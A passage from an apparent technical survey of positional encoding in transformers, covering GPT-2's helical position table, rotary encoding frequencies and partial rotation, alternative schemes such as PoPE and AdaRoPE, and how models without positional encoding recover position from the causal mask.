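This is highest at j = i − k for every i, so a single weight matrix expresses the rule for the whole text. Position vectors along a straight line would not allow this. If the vector for position i were a fixed vector plus i times another, the score for a given i would be a linear function of j, so the highest score would always be at one end of the text.

A circle would return to its starting point, so distant positions would share a vector, but the helix's third dimension keeps them apart. Normalisation may explain why the curve coils rather than stretching into a straight line. Far along a straight line, neighbouring vectors point in almost the same direction, so dividing by their size leaves almost no difference between them. A coil can be long while staying at a moderate distance from the centre, which is consistent with the stable vector lengths Gibson found.

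None of this proves that GPT-2 has a helix because it helps the model look back, an explanation the readers offered as intuition. Training might instead produce a helix whenever the statistics look the same throughout a text, much as the months form a circle in word vectors. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* proposes a different use, in which GPT-2 measures the distance between two copies of a token from their positions on a smooth curve, but it demonstrates this only in a simplified setting.

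*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* gives direct evidence that attention heads can use position vectors to look back a particular number of tokens. It examines a two-layer model with attention and no MLPs, run on position vectors without token vectors. From position 8, one first-layer head gave its highest score to position 7. Another put 0.59 of its attention two tokens back, 0.28 one back and 0.10 three back. Adding token vectors made both patterns more diffuse, perhaps partly because normalisation shrinks the positional part more when the summed vector is larger.

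Such rules don't always need a rotation. In *Sparse attention 4*, a toy model that sees only four tokens learned to attend to the previous token using two-dimensional position vectors. Training moved the previous token's position vector to the opposite side from the other three, and the head's weights gave higher scores to pairs of vectors on opposite sides. This works for one current position, but a rule that covers all 1,024 of GPT-2's positions needs vectors with more regular structure.

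### What happens when neighbouring positions share a vector

A previous-token head attends almost entirely to the token just before the current one. If such heads in GPT-2 small use that token's place on the helix to find it, each position must have a different vector. Yedidia tested this in a follow-up by dividing the table into groups of neighbouring rows and replacing every row with its group's average. With groups of ten, positions 40 to 49 share one vector, so the table no longer contains information about their order.

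GPT-2's output hardly changed with groups of 5, 10 or 20. In one prompt, the model had to repeat the string " apple orange", and it still gave " apple" a probability above 99% as the first word. When the string was " orange apple", it gave " orange" an equally high probability. The attention patterns of the main previous-token heads, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11, also hardly changed. Performance began to break down with groups of about 50 or 100. The model therefore seems to need the table for rough position, but can recover the order of close neighbours in some other way.

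Yedidia's explanation is that the causal mask lets each position attend to one more token than the position before it, so early heads that spread their attention widely can write a new position signal into the residual stream. To isolate this signal, Yedidia gave the model one token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average hidden state. After the first layers, the remainder was again a helix, in almost the same three dimensions as the original but with a different shape.

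Heads 2.2 and 3.3 apparently attend to the previous token by using queries that point along the curve of this second helix. Such a query gives steadily higher scores to later positions. The mask removes everything after the current token, and the head gives a lower score to tokens that match the current one, so the previous token has the highest remaining score. A query that pointed at the previous position couldn't single it out, because neighbouring positions on a slow curve lie in nearly the same direction and their scores would differ less.

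For a circle of radius 1 with 100 positions per turn and a penalty of 0.2 on the current token (both invented), the scores are:

| Tokens back | Query points at the previous position | Query points along the curve | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.998 | 0 | −0.200 |
| 1 | 1.000 | −0.063 | −0.063 |
| 2 | 0.998 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.992 | −0.187 | −0.187 |

The previous token leads by 0.002 in the first method and by about 0.06 in the second, so noise from the rest of the residual stream affects the second much less. The second method also explains an error that Yedidia observed. When a token occurs twice in a row, the penalty on matching tokens applies to the previous token too, and the head has trouble attending to it.

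Head 4.11 has a much sharper pattern, which Yedidia attributes to signals from the earlier previous-token heads. Averaging the second helix in groups of ten just before head 2.2 badly damaged that head's pattern. Doing the same just before head 4.11 did little harm, as expected if 4.11 relies mostly on the output of heads 2.2 and 3.3.

In another test, Yedidia left the table intact and stopped every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. The pattern of head 4.11 then broke down at those positions. This confirms that the head depends on earlier attention, but the block also removed information about which token came before, so the test doesn't show that the pattern broke down for lack of positional information.

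Yedidia later published the same plots for all 144 heads and reported that averaging the rows made little difference to most of them but was important for heads 0.4 and 0.7, two of the three heads with local kernels. These heads act before any other head could have written a new position signal, so they can tell positions 44 and 45 apart only by using the table. The fine position information in the table therefore affects attention in the first layer, though the model apparently still worked without it on Yedidia's prompts. Measuring loss on ordinary text would show how much the averaging reduces accuracy.

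### Position features in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is another way to decompose the input. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024) studies one that another researcher had trained on the sum of GPT-2 small's token and position vectors. This sum comes before any attention, so Chughtai and Lau could compute every possible input to the autoencoder by adding each token vector to each position vector.

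Of the autoencoder's 24,576 features, only about 50 responded to position. These were almost entirely separate from the token features, so the autoencoder had separated the token and position vectors without any information that the network adds them. Each position feature typically covered a range of neighbouring positions, while the first few positions had one or more features to themselves. Before the autoencoder set negative values to zero, a position feature's response was close to a sine wave along the text, with only one peak above zero within the 128 tokens of each training text.

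The ranges are partly a product of the method. Neighbouring rows of the table are so similar that a penalty on the number of active features discourages the autoencoder from learning a separate feature for each. Chughtai and Lau expect the number of position features to change with the size of the autoencoder, even though the model's table stays the same. They also point out that a list of features doesn't show how the features are arranged geometrically. One could label 50 features "positions 30 to 38", "positions 39 to 48" and so on without learning that their directions lie along one smooth curve.

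Past position 128, the autoencoder failed. Features for early positions became active at late ones, and a feature for arrows such as "->" responded to the fragment "leep". The reconstruction was worse than a random vector of similar length. GPT-2 itself handles these positions normally, but the autoencoder failed because it had never received their vectors in training. An investigator who trusted its features on long texts would get wrong answers about both position and tokens.

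### How much of the table the model uses

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that, for a group of heads in layers 1 and 2, a linear function of the position table accounts for 61 to 67% of the variance in what the heads write into the residual stream. These heads evidently pass on absolute position, but later layers might not use it.

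*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) reports an experiment on GPT-2's position vectors. To produce an acronym, the model has to choose the capital letters of successive words in order, so some of its later heads need information about each word's position. The researchers swapped the position vectors of the first and third words, along with the attention from these words to the start of the text, which also indicates their position. On average, the model then predicted the acronym's third letter where the first belonged. Later heads therefore use position to choose a word, but because the vectors and the attention were swapped together, the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the position vectors.

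The evidence that GPT-2 uses its position table is strongest at the coarsest and finest scales. The model needs the table for rough position, since making large groups of rows identical disrupts its output, and two local heads in the first layer depend on differences between adjacent rows. There is much less evidence that GPT-2 uses the table's helix. Kamoda and colleagues' steadily rising bias term already favours recent tokens without any rotation, and heads 2.2 and 3.3 use a helix that the early layers have rebuilt. A researcher could test whether GPT-2 uses the original helix by removing a single wave from the table, leaving the steady rise and the row lengths unchanged, and measuring which heads and predictions change.

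## How rotary encoding works inside attention heads

A model with rotary encoding has no position table like GPT-2's to inspect, so researchers study how rotating the queries and keys affects each attention head.

### The score as a sum over slices

Rotary encoding splits a query of d numbers into d/2 pairs and does the same with each key. Each pair is a two-dimensional slice, which one can picture as an arrow in a plane. Slice m has its own rotary frequency θ_m, the angle by which it turns per token:

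θ_m = b^(−2m/d), for m = 0 to d/2 − 1

The base b was 10,000 in the original design. With this base, the first slice turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the last by roughly one ten-thousandth of a radian.

Take a single slice. Its part of the query has length |q| and points at angle α, and its part of the key has length |k| and points at angle β. At position i the rotation adds iθ to the query's angle, and at position j it adds jθ to the key's. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and that angle is now (i − j)θ + α − β. Writing r for i − j, the number of tokens back, and adding up the slices gives the score, apart from the usual division by √d_head:

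s_ij = Σ_m |q_m| |k_m| cos(rθ_m + α_m − β_m)

The attention score depends on the positions i and j only through their difference, so the same query and key get the same score at positions 905 and 903 as at positions 5 and 3. Beyond the first layer, though, the query and key may themselves vary with absolute position, because earlier layers can write information about it into the residual stream.

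### A previous-token head from one fast frequency

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, show how a head can use these rotations to attend to the previous token. Give every token the same query and the same key, and let the key point 1 radian ahead of the query in the slice that turns by 1 radian per token. If both have length 1, the score at r tokens back is

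cos(r − 1)

The score is 1.00 for the previous token and 0.54 for both the current token and the token two back. The problem is that some tokens further back score almost as high as the previous one, because the rotation repeats about every 6.28 tokens. The token seven back scores 0.96. The token 45 back scores 0.9998, because its rotation differs from the previous token's by 44 radians, which is almost exactly seven turns.

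Longer queries and keys multiply all the scores and so sharpen the softmax. To give the previous token 100 times the weight of the token seven back, the head would have to multiply its scores by about 116. For the token 45 back, the factor is about 29,000. Adding other frequencies is much cheaper, because different slices come back into line at different distances. In a head with 64 numbers per query, the three fastest frequencies are 1, 0.75 and 0.56 radians per token. If the key leads the query by one token's rotation in each slice, the cosines are:

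| Tokens back | Fastest slice | Average of the three fastest | Slowest slice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.07 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The extra slices remove the false matches at 7 and 45 tokens but reduce the lead over the immediate neighbours. The slowest slice is useless for this job because it turns by only about 0.0013 radians over ten tokens, which changes the cosine by less than one part in a million. A match in that slice therefore scores almost the same at any short distance, which suits a head that should find a certain kind of token anywhere nearby.

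Barbero and colleagues prove that a rotary head can make this pattern arbitrarily sharp for texts up to any fixed length, and that a NoPE head can't form it at all. Their counterexample is a start marker followed by the same token twice. Without a position signal, the two copies have identical keys, so the last position gives them equal scores and neither can receive more than half the attention. The proof applies to a single head in isolation, and a stack of NoPE layers can still recover order through the causal mask.

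### Attention need not fade with distance

Jianlin Su and colleagues, who introduced rotary encoding in 2021, argued that it makes attention scores decay as tokens get further apart. Many later researchers repeated this argument to explain why rotary encoding works. The argument depends on the query and key pointing the same way in every slice. In that case, all the cosines start at 1 and move out of phase as r grows, so their sum falls.

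The curve changes with the starting angle. In the head above, the score rises from the current token to the previous one, and a larger lead could put the peak at any chosen distance. Barbero and colleagues also show that the expected score is zero at every distance if the entries of queries and keys are independent random numbers from a normal distribution. *LLM Biases* (2026) also concludes from the cosine formula, in which the lengths and starting angles depend on content, that rotary encoding can favour some positions but doesn't have to favour recent or early tokens.

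The normal-distribution result shows only that decay isn't built into the rotation. Real queries and keys aren't random, so a model may still learn it. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with learnable rotary frequencies, and one slice came to dominate the effect of distance on the scores. It lowered the scores of distant tokens. Its wavelength was about 2.2 times the training length, so it made less than half a turn over a whole text. Ordinary rotary models of the same size had no dominant slice of this kind.

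### What Gemma 7B does with its frequencies

Barbero and colleagues ran Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, on ten Shakespeare quotations to see which frequencies a trained model relies on. For each of the 128 slices in every head, they recorded the average length of the query and key parts, because a slice can't change a score by more than the product of the two lengths, |q| |k|.

In every layer, most of the length was in the slowest slices. The fastest slices had noticeable length mainly in particular heads in the first and last layers. Two of the sixteen heads in the first layer stood out, one that attends to the current token and one that attends to the previous token, whatever the tokens are. The researchers found that unusual use of the fastest slices was a reliable sign of such a head, and that the queries and keys in these heads closely resembled the construction in their proof.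 The value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate, showed no comparable pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a base of 500,000, most of the length was also in the slow slices.

Another head in Gemma uses both fast and slow slices. In "I'm", it makes "m" attend to the apostrophe, but if the apostrophe is further back, the head attends to the start of the text instead. Its keys have visible length in the fastest slices, which can distinguish an apostrophe in the previous position from one further back, and in a narrow group of slow slices. Barbero and colleagues think the slow group produces the default attention to the start.

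But the lengths are only an upper bound on influence. A slice with a long query and a long key contributes nothing if the two are at right angles. It also has no effect if it adds the same amount to every token's score, because the softmax cancels it. The slow slices in Gemma might therefore matter less than their lengths suggest. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the middle frequencies could still play a role, even though their query and key parts are short on average. Removing a slice from a trained head and measuring the change in its attention would give more direct evidence.

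Slow slices also have a weakness in long texts. With a base of 10,000, the slowest slice turns about twice over Llama 3.1's 128,000-token context. A query and key that match perfectly at close range get the opposite score when they are about 31,000 tokens apart, so the match counts against the right token. With a base of 500,000, the slice turns by only 0.26 radians over the whole context, and the matching pair keeps 97% of its score. Barbero and colleagues suggest that a larger base helps with long texts for this reason, rather than because of slower decay.

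If the slow slices serve to match content, a model shouldn't need to rotate them. The team tested this by training versions of Gemma 2B from scratch with a context of 8,000 tokens. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions with answers:

| Slices that rotate | Wiki | FlanV2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| All, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
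| All but the slowest quarter | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| None | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

Rotation clearly matters, since a model without it has a Wiki perplexity about 9% higher. Rotating only the fastest quarter of the slices gives most of the benefit. The case for leaving the slowest quarter unrotated is weaker. Doing so lowered perplexity by 0.5% on Wiki and about 0.01% on FlanV2 compared with full rotation, but leaving the fastest quarter unrotated instead also lowered Wiki perplexity slightly. It is therefore safer to conclude that rotating the slowest slices is unnecessary than that it is harmful.

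A later test supports this reading. Karypis and colleagues trained models at five sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and found that partial rotation helped slightly at every size except the smallest. At 217 million parameters, it lowered perplexity from 18.238 to 18.227.

### Positional and symbolic heads

Labels such as "positional" and "semantic" are imprecise when they are based on looking at attention patterns. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) instead define a head's behaviour by what happens to its attention scores when the earlier tokens are shuffled and the current token stays fixed. The head acts positionally on that text if each position keeps its score whatever token is now there, and symbolically if each token keeps its score in its new position.

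A head can do both only if it gives every earlier token the same score. Suppose that "cat" stands first and "dog" second. If the head acts positionally, "dog" would get the score of "cat" after moving to first place. If it acts symbolically, "dog" would keep its own score after moving. Both can be true only if the two scores were equal to begin with. Urrutia and colleagues prove a version for heads that come close to either behaviour:

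Var(λ) ≤ D_pos + D_sym

Here λ is the list of scores for the n − 1 earlier tokens. D_pos is the total squared departure from positional behaviour over all rearrangements, divided by (n − 1)! (n − 1), and D_sym is the same quantity for symbolic behaviour. If both are small, the scores hardly vary and the head spreads its attention almost evenly. The theorem allows a head to be neither positional nor symbolic. The apostrophe head in Gemma is neither, because it depends on both the token and its position.

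For real models, the team divides the text into blocks, swaps two of them, and uses cosine similarity to compare a head's average attention to the two places before and after the swap. If a head gives the two places 0.9 and 0.1, and the swap leaves those numbers unchanged, the positional similarity is 1 and the symbolic similarity is 0.22. If the swap reverses the numbers, the positional similarity is 0.22 and the symbolic similarity is 1. A head that gives each place 0.5 before and after the swap scores 1 on both measures.

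Urrutia and colleagues used a binding task with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one of the people. In Gemma 2 2B, heads in early layers mostly acted positionally and those in late layers symbolically. They then treated each slice as a separate small head. Slow slices tended to act symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally, a pattern they also found in other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These findings extend the Gemma 7B result from a few striking heads to the whole model.

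In some heads, the fastest slices scored high on both measures, which means nearly even attention. This seems to contradict Barbero and colleagues, who found positional heads that used exactly those slices. Averaging the attention over statements may explain part of the difference. One statement in the binding task is about as long as a full turn of the fastest slice, so a head that picked out a single token by its distance could look almost even after averaging.

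A head's scores also depend on the question. When the answer was in the first statement, symbolic behaviour predominated, but positional behaviour gradually became predominant as the answer moved towards the end. "Positional head" is therefore shorthand for how a head behaves on a certain kind of text, and the definitions apply to one input at a time.

To test whether frequencies cause the behaviour, Urrutia and colleagues trained models with one layer, one head and a single rotary frequency, which they chose. In the index task, the model receives a list of symbols and a number, and must return the symbol at that position. In the retrieval task, it is given symbols paired with numbers and must return the number paired with a given symbol. They prove that a symbolic head can't solve the index task and that a simple positional head can't solve the retrieval task.

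The model did badly on the index task when rotation was too slow, mostly missing answers in the middle of the list. Rotation that was too fast ruined retrieval, with most errors on answers near the ends. The first pattern resembles the known tendency of large language models to overlook facts in the middle of a long prompt, but results from a one-head model are weak evidence that the two have the same cause.

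Positional heads need frequencies that match the range of distances they have to tell apart. A head that uses a single slice to return any item from a list of n symbols needs a different angle for each position, so the slice must not turn more than once over the list. For 100 symbols, the slice can turn at most 0.063 radians per token, far slower than the slice that suits a previous-token head.

A third task needed both abilities. The given symbol occurred at least twice with different numbers, and the model had to return the number from its last occurrence. Models with one frequency failed, but models with the smallest possible form of partial rotation, one unrotated slice and one rotating slice, succeeded as long as the rotating slice didn't turn too fast.

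These experiments show that the available frequencies control what a tiny model can do. For the large models, the evidence linking frequency to behaviour is only correlational, because nobody in this study changed a large model's frequencies to see whether its heads changed type.

### Reading a head's type from its weights

Both studies so far ran the model on text. Two papers from 2026 examine how much we can learn from a head's query and key weights alone.

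Li Hengyu (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, examines the matrix M = W_Qᵀ W_K, which determines a head's scores before any rotation. If M is symmetric, two tokens get the same score whichever of them is the query, and all its eigenvalues are ordinary real numbers. A matrix that rotates vectors has complex eigenvalues, with an imaginary part. In the worked head, the key is the query turned by a fixed angle, so one might expect M to contain a rotation. Li measures this with the ratio

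D = Σ |Im λ| / Σ |λ|

where the sums run over the eigenvalues λ of M, and Im λ is the imaginary part.

In three rotary models (two Pythia models and Llama 3 8B), the five strongest previous-token heads had median D values between the 79th and 89th percentile of all heads in the same model. In three models with learned position vectors and one with ALiBi, the medians were between the 14th and 26th percentile. This fits what each design requires, since GPT-2 can find the previous token by matching similar position vectors, and ALiBi adds its distance penalty outside the query-key weights. All three rotary medians were higher than the other four, but with only seven models this would happen by chance 1 time in 35 even if the encoding made no difference.

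Li next asked whether the rotary slices account for the link between D and previous-token attention. Controlling for measures of the rotation in each slice removed 61% of the link in the smaller Pythia model and 38% in the larger one. If this reduction reflects how rotary encoding pairs numbers and assigns them frequencies, scrambling the pairs should remove it. Li therefore shuffled the rotary columns of the query and key weights. This leaves M and D unchanged and keeps the same columns rotary, but it pairs the numbers incorrectly and assigns them the wrong frequencies.

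The scrambled controls still removed 31 to 38% of the link on average. The true pairing did better than nearly all of 50 scrambles in the smaller model (p = 0.039) but not clearly better in the larger one (p = 0.12). Pythia rotates only a quarter of each query and key, so much of the controls' effect may simply reflect a previous-token head putting its weight in the rotary quarter. This test gives little support to the finer claim that one can read the use of particular frequencies from D.

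An intervention gives firmer evidence that the rotation matters. By a standard identity, the score of the worked head is

cos(r − 1) = cos(1) cos(r) + sin(1) sin(r)

The second term distinguishes tokens ahead from tokens behind. Without it, the score is 0.54 cos(r), which is 0.54 for the current token and 0.29 for the previous one, so the head would attend to the current token. Li removed the corresponding terms from one head at a time in the three rotary models and measured the effect on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by predicting "B" after "A B … A". Induction depends on a previous-token head, which records at B that A came before it, and a later induction head, which uses that record to find B.

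In each model, the most damaging head to ablate was one of the two strongest previous-token heads. Ablating it raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24 in the smaller Pythia model, from 0.56 to 1.11 in the larger one and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama. Between 92 and 99% of heads had almost no effect when ablated.

A trained model can depend on a mechanism that it could have learned without. Li trained two-layer models from scratch with a penalty that drove the same sine terms to zero. The models still learned induction, about 1.4 times more slowly, and their previous-token heads still scored the previous token highest. Without the sine terms, the score treats one token back and one token ahead alike, but the causal mask hides the token ahead. Other penalties also slowed training but didn't prevent induction. In public checkpoints of two Pythia models, the rotation in the previous-token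 head became prominent at the same time as the behaviour, and before then the weights didn't show which head would become the previous-token head.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a different number. If R(r) is the rotation that corresponds to r tokens, the score matrix at that distance is W_Qᵀ R(r) W_K. Bento compares its change from the unrotated matrix M with the size of M itself:

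ρ = average over r of ‖W_Qᵀ (R(r) − I) W_K‖² / ‖M‖²

with r = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length, and I as the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. If ρ is zero, the head's scores are the same at all these distances for any text. A head whose weights lie mostly in slow slices has a small ρ, and one that relies on fast slices has a large one.

In four open models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with small ρ tended to be the induction heads (rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74). This makes sense because an induction head attends to a matching record wherever it is, so it should have low sensitivity to distance. But ρ only narrows the search for induction heads. The ten strongest were in the lowest 7% of heads by ρ in TinyLlama 1.1B, but finding all ten in Mistral 7B would require searching the lowest 30%.

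Bento stresses that ρ measures a head's capacity to respond to position, not whether it does. A head can have weights in the fast slices that the vectors in real text never activate. The lengths in Gemma likewise don't measure the actual influence of its slices, but ρ is one step further from behaviour because it ignores the inputs altogether.

### Separating content from position

In the rotary formula, the preferred distance depends on α − β, the difference between the starting angles of query and key. Both angles come from the tokens' vectors. A change in content can therefore shift where a head looks as well as how strongly it matches. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, remove this term. Their design, PoPE, treats each single number in a query or key as a length and takes the angle from position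 alone:

s_ij = Σ_c σ(q_c) σ(k_c) cos(rθ_c + δ_c)

The function σ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) makes every length positive, and δ_c is an offset that each head learns and applies to all tokens. Since each number has its own frequency, a head has twice as many frequencies as before.

The clearest result is on a task that needs this separation. The model receives a string of letters, one letter from that string and a shift. Given "z" and −3, for example, it must output the letter three places to the left of "z" in the string. Transformers with PoPE averaged 94.8% accuracy over three random seeds, and those with rotary encoding averaged 11.2%.

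The differences were much smaller on ordinary text. On web text, PoPE lowered perplexity from 21.55 to 21.33 in a model with 124 million parameters and from 15.85 to 15.45 in one with 774 million. The gain may grow with model size, but three sizes are too few to rely on the trend.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from separating content and position. Without σ, PoPE did no better than rotary encoding. This could be because a negative "length" has the same effect as half a turn, which lets content shift the preferred distance again. But Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also tried a function that sets negative numbers to zero, which prevents the half-turn just as well, and perplexity was still 21.55, so something about the smooth function itself must matter.

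Other proposals keep the rotary formula but change the frequencies. In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that heads with different functions need different frequencies. When they trained a single head to report whether a marked token lay inside a window of positions, it used only a narrow range of its fixed frequencies, leaving most of each query and key vector unused. The head used slower frequencies for wider windows. AdaRoPE therefore lets each head learn its own frequencies and a factor that sharpens or flattens its attention as the text gets longer.

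A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 57.9% on seven language tests with AdaRoPE, 56.7% with rotary encoding, 56.5% with partial rotation and 55.3% with no positional encoding. In a smaller model with AdaRoPE, making the heads share one set of learned frequencies raised the training loss from 2.663 to 2.685, compared with 2.692 for plain rotary encoding. Removing only the sharpening factor raised the loss to 2.683, so the frequencies account for only part of the improvement.

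Karypis and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sharing frequencies. Their LeRoPE also learns them, but it performed best when all layers and heads used the same set, which adds only 32 trainable numbers to a model. At 2.5 billion parameters, a rotary model would need 3.4% more training compute to match it. The gain is small but probably real, since at 217 million parameters the worst of three LeRoPE runs beat the best of three rotary runs.

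The frequencies LeRoPE learned support the idea behind partial rotation. Fast slices kept frequencies close to their usual values, while those too slow to be useful within the training length almost stopped rotating. The exact values matter too. A new model trained with these frequencies fixed from the start got 64% of LeRoPE's gain, while a model that only stopped rotating the slowest quarter of slices got 10%.

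The disagreement about sharing frequencies may arise because the models differed in what else could be adjusted. When a model is trained from scratch, a head can come to favour certain frequencies by putting more weight in some slices than in others, so separate sets of frequencies may add little. In a finished model, those weights are already set. Wang and colleagues used AdaRoPE to extend Llama 3 8B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, freezing its weights and training only the frequencies and sharpening factors on 100 texts. The extended model scored 51.9% at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts. It scored 12.8% with YaRN, a common method that rescales the frequencies identically for all heads. At 8,000 tokens, the original model scored 82.4%, compared with 82.1% with AdaRoPE and 75.8% with YaRN.

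In the smaller SmolLM2 1.7B, which had lower scores throughout, forcing the heads to share frequencies reduced the score at 64,000 tokens from 15.8% to 10.7%. Slowing all the rotations uniformly especially harms a previous-token head, because the angle in its weights no longer matches one token's rotation and its attention peak moves further back.

Bento tried a cruder version of the same idea by applying YaRN only to the half of Mistral 7B's heads with the highest ρ. On short texts, this gave a perplexity of 12.9, compared with 19.4 with YaRN on all heads and 7.6 for the unmodified model. Bento tested only lengths that the unmodified model could already handle, so the trial doesn't show that the method extends a model's context. The choice of heads is also puzzling, because previous-token heads should have a high ρ, and uniform slowing disturbs those heads most.

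### Partial rotation in released models

Released models use partial rotation in more than one form. The Pythia models rotate a quarter of each query and key. More recently, according to Google's *Gemma 4 31B* model card, the global attention layers of the Gemma 4 family use proportional RoPE, or p-RoPE, the name Barbero and colleagues gave their scheme. Raschka also lists it among the changes from Gemma 3 in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*.

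In Gemma 4, only the global layers, about one in six, leave slices unrotated. They rotate a quarter of their slices, with a base of 1,000,000, while the local layers, which see only nearby tokens, rotate every slice with a base of 10,000. In Barbero and colleagues' experiment, rotating only a quarter of the slices in every layer worked worse than full rotation. Partial rotation presumably works in Gemma 4's global layers because the local layers still supply precise information about nearby order. The global layers also have to match content across up to 256,000 tokens, the range over which slow rotation disrupts matches most. Google changed other parts of the attention layers at the same time, including the number of keys and values, so we can't attribute Gemma 4's better results on long texts to partial rotation alone.

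## How networks work out position for themselves

Gemma 4 leaves part of each query and key unrotated in its global layers, and other models omit positional encoding from whole layers or from the entire network. A network can then recover position from the causal mask, with a precision that depends on the tokens in the text and the network's number of layers.

### Counting by averaging

Suppose that every text begins with a start marker and that a head in the first layer attends equally to all the tokens it can reach. In one entry, the marker's value vector has a 1 and every other token's has a 0. Counting positions from 1, the token at position i can attend to i tokens, including itself, so the head's output in that entry is

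(1 + 0 + … + 0) / i = 1/i

This gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 at positions 1, 2, 4 and 10. Every position gets a different number, but the gaps between neighbouring positions' numbers shrink quickly. The numbers at positions 100 and 101 differ by only about 0.0001.

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that suitable weights in the first layer can compute every token's absolute position and write it into the residual stream. They also prove that heads in later layers can then produce scores that depend on distance:

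q_n · k_m = f_content(q, k) + f_distance(n − m)

This is compatible with the proof by Barbero and colleagues that a single NoPE head can't form a previous-token pattern, because the proof covers only a head with no layers before it. Their counterexample is a start marker followed by the same token twice. If an averaging head in the first layer processes this sequence, it writes 1/2 at the first copy and 1/3 at the second, so the two copies can have different keys in the second layer.

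Suppose the first MLP turns these fractions into the position j and its square. A second-layer head at position i can then combine the query (2(i − 1), −1) with the key (j, j²):

score = 2(i − 1)j − j² = (i − 1)² − (i − 1 − j)²

The first term is the same for every j, so the softmax cancels it. The second term is largest at j = i − 1, the previous token. If the head multiplies its scores by 5, the previous token gets about 150 times the weight of either of its neighbours.

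This only works if the network represents i and j accurately. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that distinguishing neighbouring positions by 1/i requires weights that grow rapidly with the length of the text. A head that used 1/i directly would have to multiply it by about 47,000 to give position 100 a hundred times the attention it gives position 101, and by about 4.6 million to do the same for positions 1,000 and 1,001.

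The method also needs tokens that differ from each other. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, prove that a NoPE transformer gives the same output at every position if all its input tokens are identical. This happens because attention takes an average of vectors, and when the vectors are identical, the average is the same however many there are.

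### What probes find in models without positional encoding

A start marker isn't necessary if the tokens are varied. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, analysed a network with random weights. Attention in such a network is nearly even, so at position m a head averages m unrelated value vectors. Their entries partly cancel, and the output gets shorter as m grows. The variance of each entry is

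Var(o_m) = d²σ⁴ / m

where d is the length of the residual stream vector and σ is the standard deviation of the random weights. With typical values for a small model (d = 768, σ = 0.02), the variance is 0.094 at position 1, 0.0094 at position 10 and 0.00094 at position 100.

To test whether a probe can use this signal, Chi and colleagues fed random vectors into an untrained network with frozen weights. They then trained the probe, a small neural network, to predict each vector's position from 1 to 512. Its average error was lower than the 128 positions that always guessing the middle would give, and its accuracy improved with the number of layers it could draw on.

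An untrained network therefore passed the same kind of test that Haviv and colleagues gave their trained NoPE models, so a probe's success at predicting position doesn't prove that training created a mechanism for tracking it. In the trained models, the probe was no better than chance at the first layer but could predict position by the fourth. It also recovered more about absolute position from the NoPE model than from one with ALiBi. Its predictions were most accurate near the start of the text.

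Chi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy at later positions to the flattening of the 1/m curve. If the 768 entries varied independently, a variance estimate from a single vector would have a random error of about 5%. An estimate that precise can distinguish position 10 from position 12, whose variances differ by 17%, but not position 100 from position 102, whose variances differ by 2%.

The signal partly survives training. In a NoPE model that Chi and colleagues trained on web text, the first layer still attended almost evenly, and the variance of its output closely followed the predicted curve. Higher layers departed from the curve, and Chi and colleagues suggest that these layers rely more on meaning than on position.

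*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes instead that the position signal is the similarity between nearby vectors. Averaging the token vectors evenly would also produce this similarity, since the averages at positions 100 and 101 share 100 tokens. If the token vectors are unrelated and equally long, the cosine similarity of the averages at positions i and j (with i < j) is about √(i/j). That is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101, and 0.71 for positions 100 and 200. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by rescaling all attention outputs to the same length, which would remove the variance signal but preserve the similarities.

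### What training makes of the mask

The theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. To investigate what training does find, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of a trained NoPE model with those of models that had positional encodings. The patterns were closest to those of T5's relative bias, which adds a learned number to the score for each distance, and furthest from those of rotary and absolute encodings. However, the comparison used only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so it is weak evidence about what most heads do.

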